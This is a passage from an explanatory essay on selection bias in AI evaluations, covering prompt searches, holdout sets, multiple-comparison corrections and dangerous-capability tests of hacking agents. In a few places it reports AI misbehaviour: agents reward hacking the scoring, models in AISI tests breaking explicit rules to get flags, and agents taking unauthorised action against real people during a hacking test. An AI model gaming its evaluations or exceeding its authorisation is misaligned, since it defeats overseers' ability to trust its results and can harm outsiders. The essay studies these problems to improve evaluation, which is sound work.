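This distinction keeps a broken tool from hiding an ability, but it leaves evaluators with a choice to make after seeing the results. If they examine only the failures, every correction raises the score. That may be acceptable when the main worry is underestimating a model, but to claim that the model passes, they also have to examine the successes.

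METR's current practice includes both checks. Its staff choose the agent software on a small development set and fix spurious failures there. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Automated tools and people then look for reward hacks, in which the agent gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Several reviewers check the suspicious runs and settle the final scores. METR also checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

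Six runs per task can't replace a larger sample of tasks. In METR's figures, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further runs add information mainly about the tasks with mixed results.

A separate test set also doesn't settle how to analyse the results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve it fits to them, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, even though no agent had changed and nobody had rerun a task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that modelling choices matter more when models solve nearly all of the tasks.

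### When there are few tasks

Long tasks are expensive to write and check, so tests of advanced agents often have few of them. METR increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but still warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The essay *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of zero on tasks of two to four hours came from only six tasks, mostly in cybersecurity. If the model could solve 30% of such tasks, it would still fail all six about 12% of the time.

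Splitting a very small set can make the estimate worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this with code-writing tasks, where the candidates were 18 settings for the randomness of the model's output instead of prompts. Only 64 tasks were available for the evaluation. At the smaller budget, the top score was 2.6 points above the reference on average. One split almost removed that bias, but its typical error was 4.3 points because so few tasks were left to measure the winner. Averaging over ten splits cut the typical error to 1.9 points. (These figures use the soft-weighted reference, so part of the top score's excess is again the real advantage of the best setting.)

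With 20 or 30 tasks, organisers can use repeated splits to describe how well the search works, but they can rarely tell whether one prompt meets a 60% threshold. Spending the money on new tasks would be better. If they can't do that, they can report the result on the tasks they have and make no claim about other tasks.

### When the holdout has leaked

A modest leak of holdout tasks can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose a prompt's true success rate is 50%, but the model has seen 40 of the 200 holdout tasks with their answers and gets all 40 right. It solves half of the other 160 on average, so its expected score is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

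If the answers to the holdout tasks were in the model's training data, they raise the scores of all prompts. Comparing the winner with the starting prompt on those same tasks would then remove some of the error, though the absolute score would remain too high. If contestants saw the answers instead, anyone who used them has an advantage, and the comparison doesn't help.

The safest remedy is to write the holdout tasks after the prompt is final and the model's training has ended. Organisers who reuse older tasks can add some new ones of the same difficulty and compare scores on the two sets, although with 50 new tasks the comparison would detect only a large leak. Organisers also have to prevent leaks during the test. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only providers that agree to keep none of the data.

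Secret tasks can still be predictable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of the tasks in one of METR's main collections are public, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks. The model might really improve at those tasks, and a holdout set of the same kind would correctly show the improvement. But that improvement would not be evidence of equal progress on other long tasks.

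Secret holdout tasks help when people have fit a prompt so closely to known tasks that the model looks stronger than it is. METR gave such tasks a fairly low priority in 2024, but it was considering the opposite risk, that a company could make a dangerous model look weak. A company could do that simply by putting little effort into the agent, and hidden tasks wouldn't prevent it.

### When the bar is one unsolved problem

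When the test is a single open problem, there are no other tasks to hold back for a retest, and a proof that has been checked doesn't need one. But people often go on to claim that the winning prompt reliably solves such problems, and that claim needs to be tested on problems that weren't used to choose the prompt.

Suppose 300 people each try a different prompt once on the same problem, and one of them gets a proof. That prompt may be unusually good, or all 300 prompts may have had about a 1 in 300 chance of success. The organisers can run the winning prompt unchanged ten more times on the same problem and model, without giving the model access to the published proof. If the prompt is no better than the others, it will fail all ten times with a probability of about 97%. If it works half the time, it will almost certainly succeed at least once. This retest uses new runs to check the prompt,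 just as a retest for a minimum score would use new tasks.

The first success doesn't count towards the success rate, because it is the reason the organisers chose the prompt. If the ten new runs produce two proofs, the estimate is 2 in 10, not 3 in 11. That estimate applies only to this problem. To show that the prompt helps with other open problems, the organisers would have to try it on a list of problems chosen in advance and count the failures.

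METR argued in 2024 against setting a bar at "the model does this at least once" for its routine tasks, because such a result varies a lot between tests and an evaluator can rerun the test until they get the result they want. It made an exception for tasks such as building a biological weapon, where one success among many parallel attempts could be what matters. For those, it suggested giving the agent about ten times the usual resources and letting it decide how to divide them between parallel attempts, retries and one long attempt. Fixing the total beforehand prevents an evaluator from adding attempts until one succeeds.

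## Statistical corrections after the search

Sometimes nobody can retest the winning prompt on new tasks. The provider may have withdrawn the model, or the test may consist of exam questions that took experts years to write. The organisers then have only the scores from the search, and how much they can correct for selection bias depends on whether they kept the scores of the losing prompts.

### Testing every prompt at once

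Suppose the invented contest used yes-or-no questions, so guessing gets 50% right on average, and the organisers kept all 100 scores. To find out which prompts do better than guessing, they calculate a p-value for each one, which here is the chance that guessing would score at least as high. With a single prompt, 59 right answers would bring the p-value below the usual limit of 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the original p-value has to be below 0.0005, which requires at least 67 right answers. The chance of accepting even one prompt whose answers are only guesses is then at most 5%. This holds however similar the prompts' answers are, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the correction is too strict when the answers are similar. If all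 100 prompts were copies of one prompt and produced identical answers, the right threshold would still be 59.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and accepts at least as many prompts. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 100, the next by 99 and so on, and stops at the first result above the significance level. The threshold for the top-scoring prompt is the same as before, so the method can only help prompts ranked below it.

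False discovery rate control is looser: it limits the average share of accepted prompts that are no better than guessing. In the usual procedure, the organisers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/100. They accept that prompt and all those ranked before it. If ten prompts each got 64 right, their p-values would be 0.0033, below the limit of 0.005 for tenth place, so all ten would pass although none reached 67. The accepted prompts are a reasonable shortlist for further work, but the 5% limit applies to the list as a whole, not to each prompt on it. The limit still holds when prompts are positively correlated, but the mistakes then tend to come in groups. If the test happened to contain many questions with the answer "yes", all the prompts that make the model say "yes" too often could get onto the list together.

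The Reality Check, which Marchenko and Somov used, also allows for overlap. None of these tests estimates how good a prompt is, and a prompt that beats 50% may still have a true rate below the 60% bar. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 prompts, a prompt would need at least 77 right answers to show that its true rate is above 60%, and the winner got only 62.

### Shrinking the scores

The organisers can estimate the winner's true rate with empirical Bayes shrinkage, which moves its score towards the average of all the prompts by an amount based on the spread of the scores. Suppose the 100 scores have an average of 47 and a standard deviation of 6, which is a variance of 36. If errors are independent, luck on a 100-question test contributes about 25 of that variance, leaving 11 for real differences. About 31% of the winner's 15-point lead is then real, and its estimated true rate is 51.6%.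 The variance of 36 is uncertain by about 5, so the estimate could easily have been 50% or 53%.

Overlap changes the calculation substantially. If the prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance due to luck is common to all of them and doesn't spread their scores apart. Luck then accounts for only 12.5 of the observed variance of 36, and the winner's estimated rate rises to 56.8%. The organisers need the results for each question to tell which estimate is closer, because these show how noisy the difference between two prompts' scores is. Shrinkage can't remove the common luck. If the questions were unusually easy, the average of 47% is too high. In this example, the common luck gives that average a standard error of about 3.5 points.

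The method usually assumes that true quality follows a normal curve. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, tested the method with this assumption in simulations of a programme that picks neighbourhoods where poor children later earn more. The curve fitted the real data imperfectly, and the intervals contained the right value from 1% to a little over 80% of the time, depending on the metropolitan area. Prompt pools can also depart from the curve, as Hu and Tang's did when a few rewrites were very bad.

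### Confidence intervals for a winner

Andrews and colleagues wanted intervals that don't depend on any assumption about how true quality is distributed. Their main example is JOBSTART, an American training programme for people who had left high school early. Of its 13 sites, only San Jose had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried the San Jose model at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. In simulations with realistic differences between sites, the best site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

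The paper compares three corrections, which are easy to try on the contest. Suppose the winner scored 62% and the runner-up 61%, with independent errors and a standard error of 5 percentage points for each score. The ordinary 95% interval for the winner is about 52% to 72%.

- **Projection.** The organisers make the intervals for all 100 prompts wide enough to be right together 95% of the time, then read off the winner's. It runs from about 45% to 79%.
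- **Conditional.** They consider only the cases in which this prompt wins, which means it scored above 61. A score of 62 is barely above that cutoff, so it would be unsurprising even from a poor prompt. The estimate drops to about 45%, and the interval runs from zero to 69%.
- **Hybrid.** They apply the conditional method but use a slightly wider projection interval as an outer limit. The result is about 42% to 70%.

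If the runner-up had scored 52 instead, the conditional estimate would be 61.8%, almost the same as the raw score. The 2024 paper *Selective inference is easier with p-values* gives a quick version of this test that a reader can run with just the top two scores. The winner passes at the 5% level if its p-value is less than a twentieth of the next smallest. With independent errors, a prompt that got 65 yes-or-no questions right would pass only if the runner-up got 59 or fewer.

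San Jose was so far ahead that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Selection therefore can't explain the failed replication. Andrews and colleagues suspect that the other sites couldn't reproduce features such as San Jose's close ties with employers. The corrections mattered much more in the neighbourhood example, where many candidates had similar estimates. The hybrid method lowered the average estimated gain from 12.25 percentile points of adult income to 10.27 and widened the average interval from 1.13 points to 3.58. The conditional method lowered the gain to 8.19 and widened the interval to 21.46, so the hybrid method is the better default.

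Both methods require a good estimate of how the candidates' errors are correlated, and 100 questions are too few to estimate nearly 5,000 pairwise correlations well. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives an interval that is valid however the candidates' errors depend on one another. It works like a Bonferroni correction that counts mainly the close competitors, since a prompt far behind had little chance of winning. The interval gets shorter when several prompts are clearly behind, and it approaches the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead of all the others.

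This would gain nothing in the contest, where the Bonferroni margin is about 17 points. The lower end of the interval improves only if some prompt trails the winner by more than four times that margin, or 70 points. On a 10,000-question test, the same rule would start to discount prompts 7 points behind. Zrnic and Fithian applied their method to win rates on Chatbot Arena, at a 90% confidence level, and narrowed the list of models that could truly be best from nine to six.

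### Which entries could be the best

A list of possible winners is often more informative than a corrected score. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, builds such lists with a method called multiple comparisons with the best. The analyst compares every pair of models on the same test items and redraws the items many times to see how much the differences vary. A model stays on the list unless another model beats it by more than chance could explain.

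On data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% lists contained between 8 and 35 models. This undermines claims that one model is the best, but choosing the top model may still be sensible, because if 20 models differ by a tenth of a point, picking the wrong one barely affects performance.

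Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, corrected the score and the ranking together. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, found the top entry on each draw, and measured how far its score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They then averaged the excess and scaled it down to apply to the full test. Like Marchenko and Somov's bootstrap, this method preserves the overlap between entries. They drew fewer than 500 tasks because otherwise small gaps due to luck in the original scores would be treated as real differences, making the correction too small.

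The two leaders among 173 entries tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. Thirteen entries were in a leading group that couldn't be ranked from the test results. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 points to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks.

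To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The winners' scores on the first half exceeded their scores on the second by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true rates, the correction removed most of the average bias, reducing it from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error for a single winner fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The correction can subtract too much when real differences are about as large as the noise, and it doesn't address entries that people tuned to the leaderboard or never submitted.

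### When only the winner and the number of tries are known

Suppose an announcement reports only that a prompt got 65 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and was the best of 100 tries. A guessing model has about a 0.0018 chance of getting 65 or more on one try, so the score looks like strong evidence. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this chance by the number of tries, which gives 0.18. This means that if all 100 prompts only made the model guess, the best score would be 65 or higher in at most 18% of such contests. If errors are independent from one prompt to another, the figure is 16%.

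The 0.18 is not the probability that the model is guessing on the winning prompt. That probability also depends on how likely it was beforehand that the model could do the task. If the same model gets 90% on similar questions elsewhere, a reader can reasonably believe it is doing more than guessing here.

Overlap between the prompts' errors lowers the figure. If every pair of prompts has errors with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of 100 guessing prompts reaches 65 is about 7%. Using the effective number of candidates, which is 16 for such a pool, gives only about 3% (16 × 0.0018) and so overstates the significance of such a score. The effective number reproduces the average size of the largest error, but very high scores depend more on the errors that prompts don't share. For a score of 65, the pool behaves more like 40 independent prompts.

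The same two facts also allow a rough estimate of the true rate. With 100 equally good, independent prompts, luck adds 12.5 points on average, and subtracting them leaves 52.5%. This estimate is cautious because luck adds less when prompts overlap or differ in quality.

### When nobody knows the number of tries

If the announcement omits the number of tries, a reader can calculate how many would make the result unconvincing by dividing 0.05 by the p-value. For 65 right answers this gives about 28.4, so the corrected value stays below 0.05 only if there were fewer than 29 tries.

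| Right answers out of 100 | Chance from one guessing prompt | Most tries that keep the result below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 62 | 0.010 | 4 |
| 65 | 0.0018 | 28 |
| 67 | 0.00044 | 114 |
| 70 | 0.000039 | 1,273 |

The reader then has to judge whether the search plausibly involved so few tries. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions in Meta's search, and a score of 65 from a search that size would have a corrected p-value just below 0.05. Someone rewording a prompt by hand might make more than 28 tries in an afternoon, and a program that writes prompts could do it in minutes. In an open contest with thousands of entrants, even 70 right answers would be unremarkable.

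The count of tries has to include those by anyone whose success would have produced the same announcement, and any changes to the scoring or the set of questions. If people meant to continue until something worked, it should also include the tries they were prepared to make. Overlap between prompts lowers the effective number of tries. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit for a score of 65 roughly doubles.

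Break-even numbers are most useful when they are extreme. If a result would survive a million tries, the reader hardly needs to know how many there were, and if it would survive only four, it needs a retest. Between those extremes, reasonable people can disagree about how many prompts someone probably tried, and the calculation can't resolve that disagreement. It also accounts only for luck, so a prompt containing leaked answers could score 100 out of 100 and survive any number of tries.

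### Correcting a whole body of claims

Medical researchers and psychologists have long had to judge published studies without knowing how many failed ones went unpublished. One of their tools is the funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely around the same average as large ones. If the small studies with weak results are missing, one side of the funnel is empty.

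A funnel plot of claims about prompts might reveal selection, because the best of many prompts gains more from luck on a short test than on a long one. But this works only if short and long tests would show the same average gain without selection. Short tests often contain expensive, difficult tasks on which experts spend more effort per prompt, so larger gains on short tests could be real.

The p-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, uses only the significant results. If there is no real effect, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly, and a fifth of them are below 0.01. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 74% of the significant p-values are below 0.01. A high proportion of very small p-values therefore suggests that selective reporting doesn't fully explain the results.

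The p-curve can mislead when people publish the best of a fixed number of tries. Suppose many teams each test 100 useless, independent prompts and report the smallest p-value. About 64% of the significant results (those below 0.05) would be below 0.01, much like the pattern for a real effect. The p-curve works better when researchers stop as soon as they get below 0.05, because their results then collect near that limit. In prompt contests, people usually keep searching and report their top score.

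Statisticians also dispute the p-curve for its original purpose. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against using its tests, partly because stronger evidence in one study can weaken the overall result. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely accepts that the tests can behave this way but argues that it doesn't matter in practice. The method can also overestimate how often replications will succeed. According to Replication Index's *Is Z-Curve Just Another P-Curve?* (2026), it predicted a 91% success rate for the psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration repeated, but the actual rate was 36%. The blog attributes the error to large differences between those studies and favours a rival method, z-curve, which allows studies to differ in their chance of detecting an effect.

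Selection models are more general. The analyst assumes a form for the probability that a study is published given its p-value, and another for the distribution of true effects, then fits both to the published results. For example, the analyst might estimate that journals are five times as likely to publish a significant result as a nonsignificant one. The estimates depend on both assumed forms being right. If no nonsignificant results are published, the data contain no direct information about how many there were, and the estimate of that number depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

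Announced AI successes meet few of the conditions these corrections assume. A checked proof has no p-value or standard error. People choose what to announce because it is surprising or famous, not because it passes a fixed cutoff like 0.05. Many announcements concern the same few models, so they aren't independent, and the models change from month to month. The announcements also share no common effect to estimate, since a model may solve one problem every time and another never.

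### Reporting the whole range of prompts

Selecting a winner causes the bias, so reporting how all the prompts performed is one way to avoid it. *State of What Art?* proposed reporting the average score over many prompts. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues estimate the full distribution of scores with a method called PromptEval. They interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a novice might get.

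Running 100 prompts on every question is expensive, so PromptEval tests a small, balanced sample of prompt-question pairs and fills in the rest with a model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the quality of prompt i and βⱼ is the difficulty of question j. More elaborate versions estimate a prompt's quality partly from the results of similarly worded prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of performance across 100 prompts using about as many evaluations as it takes to run two prompts in full. The extremes took more data to estimate than the median. Among 15 open-weight models, the best and worst prompts typically differed by about 10 points within a subject, but by much less when averaged over all subjects.

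The formula treats a better prompt as better on every question. This can be wrong for individual questions even when it works for the overall score. In Meincke and colleagues' politeness experiment, one change of wording helped greatly on some questions and hurt on others. High percentiles of measured scores also include some luck. If prompts' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95th percentile is 9.6 points above the average for measured scores but only 4.9 points above it for true rates. PromptEval estimates scores on the fixed set of questions, so it doesn't remove luck in which questions were on the test.

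A specification curve extends the idea to the other choices in an analysis. The organisers might combine 20 wordings with three scoring rules and two ways of treating ambiguous questions, then plot all 120 results in order and mark the choices behind each. If the model passes 60% only under the most lenient scoring rule, the plot shows this clearly. But someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and adding 50 weak ones would lower the median result. The 120 results come from the same questions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between 120 separate tests.

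The main objection to reporting distributions is that skilled users don't pick prompts at random. If 90 of 100 entrants write careless prompts and ten know the model well, the average mostly reflects the careless prompts. The 95th percentile is a better guide only if the pool includes prompts written by experts. Maia Polo and colleagues varied the format of MMLU prompts, for example by changing the punctuation. The best of those prompts may score far below what an expert could achieve with worked examples, tools or a plan for the task. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the pool.

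Organisers can answer part of this objection by grouping the entrants before anyone sees a score. Suppose 20 of the 100 entrants have done this kind of work professionally, and their prompts average 56% while the others average 45%. The 56% isn't inflated by the winner's curse, because the organisers didn't choose the group by score. It estimates what a similar professional would get with one prompt, although with 100 questions it could be several points off. It doesn't show what the best professional could get after a month of work.

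## Claims that a model has a dangerous capability

A test for dangerous capabilities often has to measure what the best professional could achieve with the model after a month of work. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so the average participant's score could be falsely reassuring. Some researchers therefore want crowds to look for the best achievable result. Hacking tasks are useful test cases because a captured flag makes success fairly easy to check.

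### Early tests that understated models

Evaluators working alone have sometimes badly underestimated models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples. Meta had reported success rates of 5% on tests of one kind of memory error in software and 24% on a harder kind. In Project Naptime, a team at Google raised those rates to 100% and 76% by improving the software around the model. On InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, the best published result with GPT-4o was 40%. A team that included Petrov and Volkov reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work.

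Luck in choosing a prompt can't explain gains of 52 to 95 points. In the invented contest, even the best of 1,000 equally good prompts would gain only about 16 points. Petrov and Volkov don't say how many tries they allowed for each figure, so some of the improvement may come from extra tries. But the first tests clearly missed most of what the models could do.

Both gains came from small expert teams, so they support putting in more effort, but not using crowds in particular. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tried paying outsiders for such work when it launched a bounty for new tests and agent scaffolds in November 2024. In March 2025, Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents.

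### Palisade's two competitions

AI vs. Humans lasted 48 hours and had a prize pool of $7,500. Its 20 challenges covered code-breaking and working out what a program does, and teams could solve them on their own computers. Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later, had 62 challenges of many kinds.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved out of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse: solved out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
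| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | did not enter |
| imperturbable | 19 | did not enter |
| Cyagent | 18 | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | did not enter |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade Aider | did not enter | 3 |

In AI vs. Humans, picking the best agent adds little to the score. Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges, so the top score equals the median and is only 1.6 above the average. The scores are too close to the maximum to show which of the leading agents is best. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their software, while imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours and solved just as many challenges. He or she spent some of that time discouraging the model from guessing flags from their meaning, which suggests that a few flags contained readable words that it could guess.

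In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI had the best score, 20, and the average for the four agents was 7.5. If all four had been equally good, a score of 20 would have been nearly five standard deviations above the average, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. Petrov and Volkov say that Palisade's software wasn't designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The average therefore mostly reflects that missing feature, and CAI's score is a better guide to what models could do at the time.

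But one good agent is little evidence about what a crowd can find. CAI's developers were the only outside team in Cyber Apocalypse, and only five outside teams entered AI vs. Humans. Palisade had invited nine start-ups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted. CAI's developers came forward on their own. An open contest can miss some of the people most likely to find the best result.

The headline rankings also depend on which teams are counted. CAI came 20th of 403 registered teams in AI vs. Humans, which is the top 5%, but it was in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved anything. In Cyber Apocalypse it came 859th of 8,129 teams, which Petrov and Volkov round to the top 10%. They put it in the top 21% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge.

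*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) also reports a higher rank for the agent, which was 22nd when its developers switched it off three hours into Cyber Apocalypse. That would put it in the top 0.3%. The early rank rewards speed, since many human teams had barely started, and the final rank penalises an agent that stopped on the first day of a contest lasting several days. Neither rank shows what CAI would have solved if it had kept running.

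The two papers also differ on how much people helped. Petrov and Volkov describe the agents in AI vs. Humans as fully autonomous, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say theirs was mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision. This difference matters for a claim that a model can carry out an attack alone, but it hardly affects a claim about what a person can do with CAI.

Choosing between measures can exaggerate a result as much as choosing between agents. On the training site Hack The Box, CAI solved a set of 18 single challenges 346 times as fast as the quickest humans, though the first human solution to some of them had taken more than two days to arrive. On 11 multi-stage exercises, CAI was slower overall, at 0.59 times the speed of the quickest humans. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider the multi-stage exercises more realistic because people compete harder on them.

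### What a determined attacker could achieve

Suppose 99 prompts never get a model to break into a test network and one works half the time. A determined attacker will search for that prompt or copy it from someone who has found it. Averaging its result with the 99 failures would hide the danger, and a correction that pulled its score towards the average could hide it too. If the capability bar concerns such an attacker, evaluators should look for the best prompt.

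When many people search for a prompt that passes a dangerous-capability test, the one they find may have passed partly by luck. An attacker who copies that prompt gets its true success rate, without the luck of the original run. Evaluators can search as widely as they like, provided they then rerun the selected prompt to estimate that rate.

The search also has to resemble the attacker's. A weekend contest with modest prizes may find far less than a government's hackers could in a year, and 8,000 teams may find far more than one beginner could in an evening. Organisers should decide which attacker they mean before the search starts, then match the number of people, skills, time and spending to that attacker. If they can't match a very capable attacker, they can report the result as a minimum for what that attacker could achieve.

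Attackers may also lack the feedback that contestants get from a program that immediately checks whether a flag is right. Suppose a model produces 100 plans, of which one would work. Someone who can easily test all 100 will find it, but someone who has to choose one without being able to judge them has a 1% chance of picking it. Counting a problem as solved if any of 100 outputs is right is therefore appropriate for an attacker who can recognise a correct answer, but it greatly overstates the danger from one who can't.

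Failed tries may carry a risk for the attacker too. If each try succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

p / (p + d).

If p is 1% and there is no risk of getting caught, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If d, the risk of getting caught on each try, is 5%, the chance of success is only one in six, however many tries the attacker plans to make. A test in which failures have no consequences can't distinguish these cases.

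When the danger comes from many unskilled attackers, their average success rate may be a better measure of it than the success rate of the best prompt. If 10,000 people each try once and succeed 0.1% of the time on average, about ten will succeed. But if a good prompt spreads among them, evaluators have to estimate how many would use it and how well it would work for them.

A realistic search can do harm. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Thousands of contestants running powerful agents on their own machines would be harder to supervise than one institute, and publishing the winning prompt would make it available to attackers. For the most dangerous tasks, organisers could invite a smaller group to work inside a closed system, though this would produce fewer ideas.

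### One success, a success rate and help for a person

An existence claim is that a model has done something at least once, while a reliability claim gives its success rate under stated conditions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, contains evidence of both kinds. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. On another set of tests, using real software and hardware, its success rates were 63% for easy challenges, 30% for medium ones and 39% for hard ones, and it solved none at the highest level. The tasks differ, so the number of tries can't account for the whole gap between these results, but it could account for much of it. A model with a 30% chance of solving each challenge on each try would solve about 97% of them at least once in ten tries.

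Even for an existence claim, someone has to check how the model succeeded. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests in which all five models took shortcuts or broke explicit rules to get flags. Some shortcuts may show a worrying skill of their own, but they don't show that the model can do the intended task. A contest judged by the highest score will tend to select such runs.

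Claims that a model helps people do harm call for an uplift study. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one, a randomised trial run for AISI at RAND, a research organisation. In the trial, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, and half of the participants had AI tools. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for beginners and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

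The trial is weak evidence that the help was small. If half the participants were beginners, with about 39 in each group, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates could be as large as 22 percentage points. The models also refused some requests from half of the people who had AI, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so it doesn't measure how much newer models help.

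Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this help as a ratio:

U = success rate with AI / success rate without AI.

They recommend that researchers choose the smallest increase that would worry them, such as a fivefold one, and make the study large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting it. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 76 people in each group, roughly the size of the RAND trial before dividing people by skill. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 715 in each group.

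If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, an infinite U can also occur by chance. If each person has a 5% chance of succeeding without AI, a control group of 20 will have no successes about 36% of the time. When researchers compare many tasks and announce the one with the highest ratio, that ratio will often be high because the control group was unlucky.

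### When a growing crowd looks like a trend

A larger search can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance per try of completing a dangerous task. The chance of at least one success is about 10% with 100 tries, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000. If the number of tries starts at 100 and grows tenfold each year, a success will go from unlikely to almost certain in two years. A record of the first success on each task would appear to show rapid progress.

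To measure a trend in the model itself, evaluators need to fix both the success rate and the effort. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate that does this. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. An unusually lucky run can't change such an estimate much. But AISI later reported that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and how fast it appears to grow. Attackers can spend more as prices fall, so evaluators should publish the trend at several limits.

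Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations, shows how hard it is to separate ability from effort. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and the researchers found a clear jump in this skill.

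The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A leap in ability could explain the rise, but people were also searching much harder, since Anthropic's programme for securing software with the model included up to $100 million in credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools.

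The index also combines benchmarks that allow different numbers of tries. Many allow only one, while others count any success in 8, 12 or 16 tries. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries would score about 10%, 57%, 72% and 81% respectively. This needn't bias a comparison between models, as long as every model gets the same number of tries on a given benchmark. But someone who read the scores as the chance that one attack succeeds could greatly overestimate that chance.

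On one benchmark, the researchers used the better result from two set-ups on each task for most models. They had only averaged results for Mythos Preview, so any luck from that choice would have raised other models' scores. Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting flaws therefore doesn't seem to come from more generous scoring.

### Twelve successes in twelve runs

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. AISI also reported that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. This average includes the failed attempts, which a count of first successes could leave out.

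The December result is much stronger evidence of reliability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with better security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

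Selection is very unlikely to produce 12 successes in 12 runs. A set-up that worked half the time would succeed in all 12 runs in only 1 of 4,096 tests. Even if 100 such set-ups were tested, the chance that at least one would succeed in all 12 runs is about 2.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's result implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower bound is 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

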